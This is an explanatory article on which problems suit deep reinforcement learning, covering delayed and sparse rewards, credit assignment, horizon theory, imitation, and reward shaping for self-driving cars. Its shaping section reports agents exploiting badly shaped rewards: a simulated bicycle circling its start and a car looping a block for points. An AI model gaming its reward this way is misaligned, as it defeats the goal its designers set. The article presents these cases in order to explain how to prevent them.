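# Which Problems Suit Deep Reinforcement Learning: Delayed Reward, Sparse Success and End-to-End Driving

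## Learning by trial and error, and three ways a reward can come late

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network, which is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, selects the program's actions. *From Reinforcement Learning to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Agostinelli, Hocquet and colleagues, 2018) traces reinforcement learning to the psychology of animal learning and the theory of optimal control. In psychology, Thorndike proposed in 1911 that responses followed by satisfaction become more likely to recur. In control theory, Bellman introduced a mathematics of multi-step decisions in 1954. Reinforcement learning has since produced strong players of backgammon, Go and Atari games, and controllers that dispatch elevators or keep a helicopter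 hovering upside down.

Deep reinforcement learning suits some problems far better than others. Much of the difference depends on how soon the reward follows the decisions that earned it, how often it comes, and whether one bad event near the end can cancel everything before it. Driving a car is difficult in all three ways.

### The loop of action and reward

At each step, the learning program, or agent, receives an observation of its surroundings, the environment, and picks an action. The environment changes in response and returns a number, the reward, along with the next observation. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the driving simulator of that name, applied this loop to a car. The agent's actions set the steering, throttle and brake. Its reward at each step was a weighted sum of five terms. Speed and distance travelled towards the goal raised the reward,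 while collision damage and overlap with the sidewalk or the opposite lane lowered it. An episode is one complete attempt, which in this case ended when the car reached the goal, hit something or ran out of time. The number of decisions in an episode is its horizon.

The policy is the rule that picks an action from what the agent observes. Training aims to find a policy with a high return, meaning the sum of rewards over the episode rather than the reward at any one step. Many algorithms discount the sum, so that later rewards weigh less:

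return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the successive rewards, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Ten more steps of delay shrink a reward of 100 to about 35 if γ is 0.9, and to about 90 if γ is 0.99. Even at 0.99, a delay of thousands of steps shrinks the reward to almost nothing.

Two more quantities link the present step to the distant result. The value function gives the return the agent can expect from each state if it keeps to its current policy. The advantage of an action is the expected return after taking it minus the value of the state, which measures how much better than average the action is. Both help with credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions caused a later reward or penalty. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin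 Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that each final success involves a vast number of internal decisions.

### A score in place of a teacher

Most neural networks learn under supervision. Each training example comes with the right answer, and training reduces the gap between that answer and the network's output. Imitation learning applies this to decisions by treating an expert's recorded actions as the right answers. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, trains a policy to predict what the expert did. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained one of their driving networks this way on about 14 hours of human driving, while their reinforcement learning agent learned without any human driving to copy.

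Copying an expert needs no reward function, and it gets a policy to a reasonable standard with comparatively little data, as Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training*. But a cloned policy that strays slightly from the expert's line meets situations that are rare in the recordings, makes worse predictions there, and strays further. Dangerous events are also scarce in the recordings. More data does not necessarily solve the problem. In *nuPlan*, Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) cite the driving system ChauffeurNet, whose developers found plain behaviour cloning inadequate for complex driving even with 30 million examples. An agent that learns by trial and error experiences the results of its own mistakes, but the score it receives measures only how well things went, without identifying which action would have been better or which decision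 did the damage.

Barto, Sutton and Watkins (1989), in *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, called tasks with delayed consequences "very common yet difficult to address with supervised learning methods". Their example was a 1983 program that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The program received no feedback on individual pushes, only a failure signal when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track.

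The program coped by learning a second thing alongside the policy. A component called the critic used the failure signal to learn a value function, and so supplied a judgement at every moment in place of the missing one. The learning rule compares two successive predictions:

error = reward received + γ × (value of the new state) − (value of the old state)

Suppose the critic rates the current state at 10. One step later, no reward has come and the new state is rated only 4. The rating of 10 was too high, so the algorithm lowers it. Over many attempts, the states just before a failure acquire low values first, then the states before those, and so on back to the decisions that led to the failure. Much of modern reinforcement learning still relies on this method. Its weakness is that the agent learns from predictions, which may be poor where it has little experience.

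The driving studies mostly use an algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced. PPO runs the current policy to collect experience and estimates the advantage A of each action taken. It then makes the actions that did better than expected likelier and the others less likely, in small steps, and starts again with fresh attempts. To keep the steps small, it maximises the average of

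min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where ρ is the action's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds that ratio within the stated limits. With ε at 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good action more than 20 per cent likelier in one round. On seven simulated robot tasks this version averaged 0.82, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result 1. Without the limit the average was −0.39. PPO can also learn from stretches of experience much shorter than an episode. A reward that falls beyond the end of the stretch then enters the estimate only through the value function.

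### Late, rare and ruinous

People speak loosely of "delayed reward" for three different conditions, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

A reward can arrive long after the action that earned it. In a large building with slow radiators, for example, the heating setting at noon determines how comfortable the rooms are at two o'clock. The agent may receive a comfort score every minute, so reward is frequent, but each score results from a setting it chose two hours earlier. The agent has to credit that setting rather than the ones it has chosen since. Pignatelli and colleagues explain that this is hard because most methods treat closeness in time as a sign of cause, and so give credit to whatever the agent did last.

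A reward can also be sparse, meaning it is zero at almost every step, typically because it comes only on completion. A door with a four-digit keypad gives a sparse reward with almost no delay. The right code opens the door at once, but 9,999 of the 10,000 codes earn nothing, and each wrong code rules out only itself.

The literature tends to confuse sparse rewards with delayed ones, partly because the two often occur together. Pignatelli and colleagues criticise this confusion. In a standard test problem, the agent must pick up a key, carry on, and later open a door with a reward behind it. Random behaviour seldom gets it through the door, so it first has to find a success, which is the problem of exploration. It must then learn that picking up the key mattered, which is the problem of credit assignment. A designer whose agent fails should want to know which problem is responsible. If the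 records contain successes and the policy still does not improve, better exploration is unlikely to help.

The remaining condition is a late failure, an event near the end of an episode that outweighs everything gained before it. For example, a robot arm may earn a point for each block it adds to a tower, then knock the tower down with the last block. The rewards can be frequent and prompt, but they are a bad guide to how the episode will turn out.

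### A trip of 10 km

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes driving as a task with delayed feedback, because much of a drive's value depends on how it ends. The paper compares three trips: in one the car reaches its destination, in another it drives well until it crashes halfway, and in the third it never leaves its parking space. Suppose the destination is 10 km away. At an average of 36 km/h and ten decisions a second, the full trip takes about 17 minutes and 10,000 decisions, and the crash at 5 km comes at about decision 5,000.

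If each drive earns one point for every 100 metres of progress, the car that is about to crash and the car that will arrive both have 50 points at the 5 km mark. Their records may be identical until the last few seconds, and someone who looked only at the average score per decision could not tell them apart. The parked car has zero at every step, so crashing scores much better than staying at home, which is the reverse of what almost anyone would choose. Only a collision penalty of more than 50 points corrects the order, and the central question in the audits of published reward functions is whether designers set the penalty high enough.

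The habits that lead to the crash may even raise the score before it. A car that follows too closely or takes a bend too fast covers more ground per decision. Barto and colleagues described the general problem in 1989. A decision with a high immediate payoff can rule out a high payoff later, so a good policy may have to avoid that decision.

However, a crash late in the trip may come soon after its cause. If the car approached a stationary lorry too fast, the decisions that caused the crash were made perhaps three seconds earlier, which is 30 steps rather than 5,000. Credit assignment is then much easier than the length of the trip suggests. It is harder when the car chooses the wrong lane two kilometres before a junction, although the consequences are milder. The delay between cause and consequence is what matters for learning, and the length of the episode only sets an upper limit on it.

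Rewarding each kilometre of progress equally has another flaw, which Knox and colleagues show by comparing two policies. One always stops exactly halfway. The other completes half of its trips and does not start the rest. Both average 5 km of progress per trip and so earn the same average reward, yet the researchers would much rather use a ride service that cancels half the time than one that always abandons them halfway. A reward for arrival alone avoids this flaw, but it treats all other stopping places as equally bad, even those a short walk from the destination.

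### What the car is given, and how researchers test it

Self-driving cars traditionally have a modular design, in which separate subsystems detect objects, predict how other road users will move, plan a path and control the vehicle. Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a small version, in which a network labelled the pixels of the camera image, a planner with five hand-written modes such as "road-following" and "hazard-stop" chose waypoints, and a standard controller steered towards them. Engineers can inspect each part of such a system. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, observe that the connections between parts are brittle, because a detector tuned for detection scores may be only loosely matched to what the planner needs.

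End-to-end driving replaces the chain with one trained model that maps sensor input to a planned path or to control commands. Its decisions are harder to interpret, a drawback that *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) singles out. The term now also covers many systems that keep internal maps or lists of nearby objects, because their developers train those parts to serve the final driving decision. Imitation is still the main way to train end-to-end systems. Guan and colleagues think reinforcement learning is most useful in addition to imitation, especially for teaching a policy to recover from its own errors.

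A simulator can give a driving policy the exact position and speed of every vehicle instead of camera images. A policy with such input is called a privileged planner. One reason to use one is the computation that realistic rendering requires, which limited Dosovitskiy and colleagues to 10 million training steps, about 12 days of continuous driving, when hundreds of millions were common elsewhere in the field. A well-known compromise, *Learning by Cheating*, first trained a privileged teacher and then trained a camera-based student to reproduce its behaviour, a procedure called distillation. Success with privileged input is evidence that an agent can learn the decisions, but it doesn't show whether the agent could still make them from images, with rain on the lens and a pedestrian half hidden behind a van.

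Test methods differ just as much. An open-loop test feeds the policy a fixed recording and measures how closely its outputs match what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions change what happens next. The crash at 5 km cannot happen in an open-loop test, because the recording continues down the road whatever the policy proposes. An open-loop test can also penalise good driving. If the human merged late, a policy that would have merged early scores lower, even though both choices were sound. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) credits Dauner and colleagues with the first systematic evidence that closeness to a recorded path does not predict closed-loop performance. A planning competition described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) is consistent with this. Planners trained on recorded driving did relatively well in the open-loop part,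 but the best closed-loop score went to a planner that consisted mostly of hand-written rules.

Three simulators recur in the research:

- CARLA is an open-source simulator of urban driving that renders camera images and reacts to the policy at every step. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 difficult routes within it, is now the default closed-loop test for end-to-end systems, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (2026).
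- nuPlan combines 1,500 hours of human driving in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore with a closed-loop test of planning. Other road users either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car, depending on the task, but the simulator does not redraw the camera view when the car leaves the recorded path.
- Waymax, which Fu, Gulino and colleagues (2023), in *Waymax*, built for speed, starts from real traffic recorded by the robotaxi company Waymo and runs entirely on the processors that train neural networks. It supplies positions and speeds and no camera images.

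Waymax's standard recordings last nine seconds each. That is long enough to include a collision and the mistake that led to it, but a car at 36 km/h covers only 90 metres in that time, less than a hundredth of the 10 km trip.

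## What theory says about long delays and rare success

Delayed reward makes learning harder in three ways, only some of which get worse as the trip gets longer. Delay adds noise to the return, the discount factor reduces the weight of distant rewards, and the agent may never receive a reward that requires many correct decisions in a row.

### Noise in the return

Suppose an agent has to learn whether braking at decision 4,000 was a good idea. It can ignore earlier rewards, since the braking cannot have caused them, but it must judge the braking by the sum of all later rewards. Suppose braking improves that sum by one point, and each later step adds an independent random amount with a standard deviation of one point. The variances of these amounts add up, so with 100 steps to go the agent needs about 800 attempts with braking and 800 without before a one-point difference between the averages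 equals two standard errors. With 10,000 steps to go, it needs about 80,000 of each.

If the return is 1 for arrival and 0 otherwise, its variance cannot exceed a quarter, however long the trip. But a longer trip involves more decisions, which are all judged by that one return. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, warns that the variance of the policy's updates does not scale by a universal factor based on the horizon alone. It also depends on how the actions vary together and on the baseline, the prediction that the algorithm subtracts from the return.

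Value functions reduce the noise by replacing most of the future with a prediction. The temporal-difference rule compares two successive predictions. The agent judges a decision by the next reward plus the predicted value of the next state, so one step of chance remains instead of thousands. However, the predictions can be biased. If the critic, which is the learned value function, was trained without stationary lorries on motorways, it may predict 40 points for approaching one when the true expectation is −20, and the policy will then learn to keep going. More updates do not help until the agent has crashed often enough to correct the critic.

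The correction can also be slow. In the simplest version, where the program keeps a table of values and updates each state from the one that follows, the effect of a crash moves back one decision per attempt. It takes about 30 crashes to reach a cause 30 decisions earlier, and about 2,000 to reach one 2,000 decisions earlier. Practical algorithms therefore blend the two approaches. PPO usually weights a prediction error n steps after a decision by (γλ)ⁿ, where λ sets the blend. At the common settings of 0.99 for γ and 0.95 for λ, an error 30 decisions later keeps about 16 per cent of its weight, and one 100 decisions later keeps about 0.2 per cent. Outcomes further away have to influence the decision through the value function.

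### A late signal or a late cause

Discounting alone has a milder effect. At ten decisions a second and a discount factor γ of 0.99, a collision three seconds ahead keeps about 74 per cent of its weight (0.99³⁰), while one 60 seconds ahead keeps about 0.2 per cent (0.99⁶⁰⁰).

Whether this discounting matters depends on when the car could still have avoided the collision. A car at 108 km/h that brakes at 5 metres per second squared stops in six seconds and 90 metres. If the driver has a clear view of a stationary obstacle, decisions made before those six seconds don't affect whether the car crashes, and at six seconds the penalty still has 55 per cent of its weight. But if a car travelling at 36 km/h is in the wrong lane two kilometres before a junction, the consequence arrives 2,000 decisions later, by which time a γ of 0.99 has reduced its weight to about two parts in a billion. A discount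 factor that is adequate for avoiding collisions can therefore prevent the agent from learning anything about its route.

Discounting also reduces the progress reward that the car loses by crashing. In the 10 km trip with one point for every 100 metres, the car receives 0.01 points per decision. The discounted sum of its future progress rewards is then at most 0.01 ÷ (1 − γ), which is one point when γ is 0.99. A crash halfway loses 50 points in the undiscounted sum but only about one in the sum that the agent maximises, so the explicit collision penalty has to provide nearly all the incentive to avoid crashing.

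Raising γ to 0.9995 restores the 74 per cent at 60 seconds. It also increases the number of decisions over which the agent effectively adds up rewards, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), from 100 to 2,000, which brings back much of the noise. Alternatively, the agent can decide less often. At two decisions a second, 60 seconds is only 120 steps, and a γ of 0.99 leaves 30 per cent. But a car that can change its action only every half second may brake too late.

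### Finding the first success

An agent can't learn from reward until it has received some. If a task consists of 20 two-way choices and gives a reward only when all 20 are right, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible sequences. An agent that chooses at random therefore needs about a million attempts on average to get its first reward. With 30 choices, it needs about a billion.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, proved that for any algorithm, however clever, there is some problem with A actions at each of T decisions where it needs about T × Aᵀ ÷ 2 steps to have an even chance of success. With two actions at each of 20 decisions, that is about 10 million steps. The theorem assumes that the same actions always lead to the same result, which if anything makes the task easier.

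The all-or-nothing reward makes this problem hard. If the agent received a count of how many of its 20 choices were right at the end of each attempt, it could change one choice at a time and find the answer within 21 attempts, even though the feedback would be just as delayed.

*On the Characteristics of Sequential Decision Problems*, by Barreto, Augusto and Barbosa, distinguishes two kinds of task by how their episodes end, and driving combines both. In an error-avoidance task, the episode ends with a mistake, such as dropping a ball, and even failures are informative because a policy that lasts longer is better. In a goal-seeking task, the episode ends with success, and policies that never succeed all look alike. The paper's example is a simulated gymnast that has to swing its feet above a bar. Evolutionary search, which scores whole policies, never found a solution, while reinforcement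 learning solved the task easily. Barreto and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning's evaluation of individual decisions. But if every step gives zero reward until the goal, reinforcement learning loses this advantage until the first success, because the value function has nothing to learn.

A car that drives at random crashes almost immediately and practically never reaches a destination 10 km away. Later in training, it routinely arrives, and crashes become so rare that they are hard to learn from. To distinguish a policy that crashes on one trip in 1,000 from one that crashes on two in 1,000, an agent needs about 12,000 trips with each, or 120 million decisions.

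Training on short tasks might avoid the need for long searches. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the term "horizon generalization" for the ability of a policy trained to reach nearby goals to do better on distant ones. Driving is a plausible candidate, at least apart from choosing the route, because many of the situations in a long drive also occur in short ones.

### Does a longer horizon need more attempts?

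In 2018 Jiang and Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes an agent needs must grow at least in proportion to the horizon, even if the reward is rescaled so that a perfect episode is always worth 1. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). The number of episodes their algorithm needs depends on the horizon only through its logarithm, which merely doubles when the horizon grows from 100 decisions to 10,000.

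The idea behind the proof is that a long episode also contains more data. Each visit to a state shows what an action does there, and the algorithm can reuse those observations to piece together simulated episodes for policies it has never run. But it takes an impractical amount of computation. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, removed that obstacle with a method that adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions the agent has seldom tried. With S states, A actions and a permitted shortfall of ε from the best policy, it needs about

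SA/ε² + S²A/ε

episodes, leaving out constants and logarithms. The leading term matches the best possible result for a contextual bandit, a problem in which each episode consists of a single decision. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence*, have since removed even the logarithm while keeping that leading term, at the price of a fixed start-up cost of about S⁸A³. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, S⁸A³ is 10²⁷.

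These results are consistent with the million attempts. If each sequence of choices leads to its own state, the 20-choice task has over a million states, and the large number of attempts comes from the large S. If a wrong choice instead sends the agent to a single dead end that it can recognise, there are only about 20 states. A systematic search then needs a few dozen attempts, but a random search still needs a million. The theorems are about systematic search, whereas PPO explores mostly by chance.

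All three theorems assume a finite set of states, fixed dynamics, rewards that are never negative, and a total reward of at most 1 per episode. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes this limit on total reward in its definition of "horizon-free" learning. A driving reward can meet the conditions on rewards, for example by giving 1 for arrival and 0 for a crash, but a running penalty for collisions does not meet them as it stands. The laws of motion are stable enough to count as fixed, but the car cannot observe other drivers' intentions.

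These theorems assume a list of states, and driving has too many to list. Five nearby vehicles, each in one of 100 positions at one of 10 speeds, already allow 10¹⁵ combinations, and a camera image allows far more. A driving policy therefore depends on its network treating similar situations alike, which the theorems leave out. They are still useful for diagnosis, because they rule out the number of decisions in a trip as the reason driving is hard to learn. The reason may well be the variety of situations.

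### When the agent hears only the outcome

The horizon theorems assume that the agent sees each reward as it earns it. Learning is harder when the agent sees only a single number at the end of the episode. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) analyzes this case for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions itself. If each of H steps is worth between 0 and 1 but the recordings give only the total, the agent needs on the order of H⁴/ε² recorded episodes, where ε is the allowed error in return. If that error is instead a fixed percentage of the maximum return, doubling the horizon quadruples the number of episodes needed. Ren and Xie found that having only the total increases the number of episodes by a factor of H, and proved that no algorithm can avoid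 this increase.

That is demanding but manageable if the recordings cover what the best policy would do and the agent's models can represent the true rewards and values. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) had already shown in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under similar coverage conditions, learning from outcomes is no harder than learning from step-by-step rewards, up to powers of the horizon. They suggested that any larger gap in practice comes from the algorithms.

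An agent that gathers its own experience can also learn from outcome-only feedback. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) presents an algorithm for which the number of attempts needed grows with H³. It also describes a problem with only two decisions in which outcome-only feedback requires exponentially more attempts as the reward function gains features, while step-by-step feedback keeps the problem easy. Two decisions involve hardly any delay, so the difficulty comes from the agent's inability to separate the two rewards within the total.

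Ren and Xie found a worse case that closely resembles safe driving. Suppose an episode of H steps counts as a success only if every step succeeds, and the recordings show only whether the whole episode succeeded. Then an agent may need on the order of 2ᴴ recordings, even if they cover every individual situation well. Driving would be close to this case if a log noted only "arrived" or "did not arrive". Real logs and simulators provide more information, because they show when a collision happened and that there was none before it. Designers lose this information when they reduce a drive to one final score.

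Many recent credit-assignment methods spread the final outcome over the steps that seem to have earned it. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *SpikeCredit*, used a spiking neural network, whose units keep a fading trace of their recent activity, and trained a small scorer to estimate from those traces how much each step contributed to the outcome. They tested it on four simulated bodies that had to move about, with all reward withheld until the end of the episode. Returns were between 723 and 1,781 per cent higher than for spiking networks without the method, which implies that the comparison networks had learned very little. On one body, the swimmer, the method also beat a network that received a reward at every step. Every episode in these tests ended with a score, so the results provide little evidence about tasks in which success almost never occurs.

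### The effective horizon

Worst-case analysis is a poor guide to which problems deep reinforcement learning will solve. To find a better one, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan assembled 155 tasks small enough to analyse completely: 67 from Atari games, 55 from a set of procedurally generated games and 33 grid mazes. Each task involves between 10 and 200 decisions. They ran PPO and DQN, an older algorithm that learns the value of each action, on every task for five million steps.

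In about two-thirds of the 155 tasks, it was optimal to always choose the action that gave the highest average return when followed by random actions. PPO solved 80 of the 104 tasks with this property and only 15 of the 51 without it.

The effective horizon generalises the observation. Imagine a planner that tries every sequence of the next k actions, follows each with m random completions of the episode, and commits to the first action of the sequence with the best average. Let mₖ be the smallest number of completions that gives it an even chance of finding an optimal policy. The effective horizon is then

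H = the minimum over k of (k + log_A mₖ)

and the planner needs T² × Aᴴ steps in all. If there are three actions and looking one step ahead works with 81 completions, H is 1 + log₃ 81, which is 5. With 50 decisions per episode the planner needs about 600,000 steps, while the worst-case formula gives more than 10²⁵.

For the choices discussed earlier, rare success lengthens the effective horizon, but delayed reward does not. When only one sequence earns a reward, a correct first choice followed by random behaviour almost never succeeds, so the planner needs an enormous number of completions and the effective horizon is about as long as the real one. When every correct choice earns a point, the effective horizon is much shorter than the real one and grows no faster than roughly its logarithm. It stays just as short if all the points arrive at the end, because a correct first choice still raises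 the average total by the same amount.

The number of steps the measure predicted had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. In 86 per cent of tasks, a simple threshold on the measure correctly predicted whether PPO would succeed. For DQN the correlation was 0.74, about the same as the 0.77 from using PPO's results to predict DQN's.

The original definition of the effective horizon covers only tasks without chance. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extends it by giving the same tasks a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous action, and by replacing the planner with an algorithm that explores at random and fits a neural network to the results. This algorithm found an optimal policy 85 per cent of the time on tasks where PPO and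 DQN both did, and never on tasks where both failed. The match supports the explanation, but the tasks still have only a handful of separate actions, and computing the effective horizon exactly requires a complete table of the task, which nobody can write for driving.

For a car, the question is still whether a better action now improves the average result when random driving follows. Braking behind a stationary lorry does, because a car that accelerates crashes sooner, but a lane choice that matters 200 seconds later makes no difference to the average, since a random driver will have left the road long before the junction. The result therefore depends heavily on the policy that drives afterwards. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan also started PPO on 82 tasks from policies that had learned from human data or a similar task. When they recomputed the effective horizon with the starting policy in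 place of random behaviour, it predicted how much starting from that policy helped. In driving, the obvious starting policy is one that imitates people.

### How far copying an expert will go

Imitation avoids the search for a first success, but its expected loss can grow with the square of the horizon. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) traces this problem to work by Ross and Bagnell in 2010. Suppose a cloned policy errs once in 100,000 decisions and cannot recover. On a trip of 10,000 decisions, it has roughly a 10 per cent chance of an error, which loses half the trip on average, so the expected loss is about 500 decisions' worth of reward. On a trip twice as long, the expected loss is about 2,000. If each error lost only 20 decisions' worth of reward before the car was back on course, the expected loss on the original trip would be about two.

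The standard remedy, called DAgger, is to let the learner drive and have the expert label the correct action in the situations the learner gets into. When mistakes are recoverable, the loss then grows only in proportion to the horizon.

Foster and colleagues showed that plain cloning can do much better than the older analysis implied, if it trains on the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy according to how little probability it gave the expert's action. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the shortfall is at most

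8R × log(2N/δ) ÷ n

where R is the largest possible return, n the number of recorded episodes, N the number of policies the learner chooses among, and δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. The horizon does not appear. The proof compares whole episodes. Until the copy and the expert first disagree they produce the same drive, so the chance of any disagreement on a trip is the same whichever of them is at the wheel, and an episode with no disagreement loses nothing.

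The result requires a return with a fixed maximum, a policy that uses the same network at every step, and an expert that the network can reproduce exactly. In the experiments, the copy had the same network design as the expert, which met the last condition. As the horizon grew, the copy's shortfall stayed flat for a simulated walker and an Atari game and rose only mildly for a small car-racing task. It also rose in a bracket-matching task, where longer sequences need a more complicated expert.

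Human drivers do not meet these conditions. Their behaviour varies, and for variable experts the guarantee weakens from 1/n to 1/√n, so cutting the shortfall to a tenth can take 100 times as many recordings instead of ten times. They also see and remember things that the network's inputs leave out. If no available policy matches the expert, the usual bound again includes the leftover error multiplied by the horizon. ChauffeurNet's difficulties after 30 million examples are consistent with this but do not prove that it was the cause. Foster and colleagues also describe tasks in which the expert's first move is very hard to copy but the correction afterwards is easy. In those tasks, a learner that practises recovering needs far less data, for reasons unrelated to the horizon.

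### When a reward adds something to the recordings

A reward function may add little when recordings of good driving already exist. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) proved in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* that, with recordings from a perfect expert and no further structure in the task, no method can improve on cloning by more than logarithmic factors. Learning from rewards as well can help more if the recordings are slightly imperfect, or if the car starts from situations that the expert did not.

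The comparison between reinforcement learning and cloning also changes when only a few decisions matter. Kumar and colleagues call a state non-critical if many actions are nearly as good as the best one and the rest are clearly worse. For example, almost any heading works in a wide tunnel, but a narrow doorway is critical. An agent trained with rewards can quickly settle on any good-enough action in the tunnel, while a clone uses its data to reproduce the expert's exact choices. The proof assumes that the return has a fixed maximum, that the recordings include every action in every state, and that the agent spends at most a fraction 1 − γ of its time in critical states. With a γ of 0.99, that is at most one decision in 100, or one every ten seconds for the car.

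An open motorway may satisfy that condition. A busy street probably does not, since a single emergency stop can last 30 decisions. In the most extreme case, which the researchers call a cliffwalk, one wrong action anywhere is fatal and the advantage disappears. Driving is usually less extreme, because a wrong steering command lasting a tenth of a second is easy to correct.

In their experiments, learning from rewards beat cloning most clearly when the data was imperfect. On three simulated robot-grasping tasks, cloning an expert succeeded in 15, 17 and 33 per cent of attempts. Offline reinforcement learning with the same amount of data from a noisier expert succeeded in 86, 90 and 92 per cent. With expert data it reached 24, 50 and 52 per cent, but only after careful tuning. Without tuning, it was roughly level with cloning or worse. In a large maze with expert data, offline reinforcement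 learning never succeeded, while cloning succeeded in about 5 per cent of attempts.

The noise helps because the agent sees what happens away from the expert's path and how to return to it. Kumar and colleagues proved that with such data the loss can grow with the square root of the horizon, while their bound for cloning grows in proportion to the horizon. The data must still include the situations that matter to the best policy often enough. Recordings of careful drivers contain few near-misses and fewer crashes, so they are weakest in the situations where an agent could learn most from a collision penalty. Developers can fill part of the gap by shifting the recorded car sideways and simulating its return to the lane, but the recording does not show how other drivers would have responded.

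## What theory says about adding intermediate rewards

When success is rare and recordings of good driving leave out the dangerous moments, a designer can still change the reward. Reward shaping adds intermediate rewards to the true reward, which measures the outcomes people care about. For example, an agent rewarded for every metre it moves towards its destination can learn from its first attempt, long before it first arrives. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers they audited, and attribute its appeal partly to driving's delayed feedback.

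The agent maximises its total reward, including any intermediate rewards the designer adds. A badly chosen intermediate reward can therefore make a bad policy the highest-scoring one, and more training then makes the behaviour worse. The designer may not notice, because the same reward can speed up learning at first but lower the agent's final performance.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The bicycle ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. The agent earned a reward for the part of each lap that brought it closer to the goal and received no penalty for the rest.

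Lecture slides by Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a short row of positions. The agent loses one point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. With a bonus of three points for every move towards the goal, a step forward earns two points and a step back loses one. An agent that moves back and forth gains one point per round trip, so without discounting or a time limit it eventually collects more than the 100 points for reaching the goal. If a step back also loses three extra points, the round trip loses two points, as it did without the bonus.

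A car that earns a point for every junction it passes has the same opportunity, since it can drive round the block.

### A bonus that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer chooses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to every state, such as how close the agent is to its goal. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent then receives the bonus

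F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on top of the true reward, where γ is the discount factor that the agent already uses. The potential works like height on a hillside: whatever the agent gains by climbing, it pays back on the way down.

Whatever potential the designer chooses, the policies that are optimal with the bonus are the ones that are optimal without it. The reason is easiest to see by adding up the discounted bonuses over an attempt of three steps, from s₀ to s₃:

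(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. For an attempt of N steps, this leaves

shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), the potential of the starting state, because it has not acted yet. If the final potential is zero, shaping changes the return of every attempt from the same starting state by the same amount. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including the mediocre ones that an agent goes through during training.

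The cancellation happens along any sequence of states, even if the policy can't fully observe them. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses this to extend the guarantee to agents that can't observe the full state. The potential can therefore use information that the policy lacks. For example, a camera-based car can receive bonuses calculated from exact positions while training in a simulator, then drive from images alone.

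Ng and colleagues also proved that this form of bonus is necessary, in the narrow sense that any other form leads to a suboptimal policy in some task. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the proofs of necessity rely on tasks constructed for the purpose. A different bonus may do no harm in the task at hand. For example, adding one point per step leaves the optimal policies unchanged if every episode has the same length. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. However, the designer has to know how the task behaves to rely on such an exception, whereas the potential-based form is safe without that knowledge.

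### What happens to the crashing car

In the earlier example of the 10 km trip, with no discounting, Φ is the number of kilometres covered, and the true reward is 10 for arrival and −C for a collision. A plain progress bonus of one point per kilometre leaves the accumulated points in the total, while the potential-based version subtracts them at the end of the trip by setting Φ to zero.

| Trip | True reward | With plain progress bonus | With Φ = 0 at the end |
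|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Crashes at 5 km | −C | 5 − C | −C |
| Never leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 |

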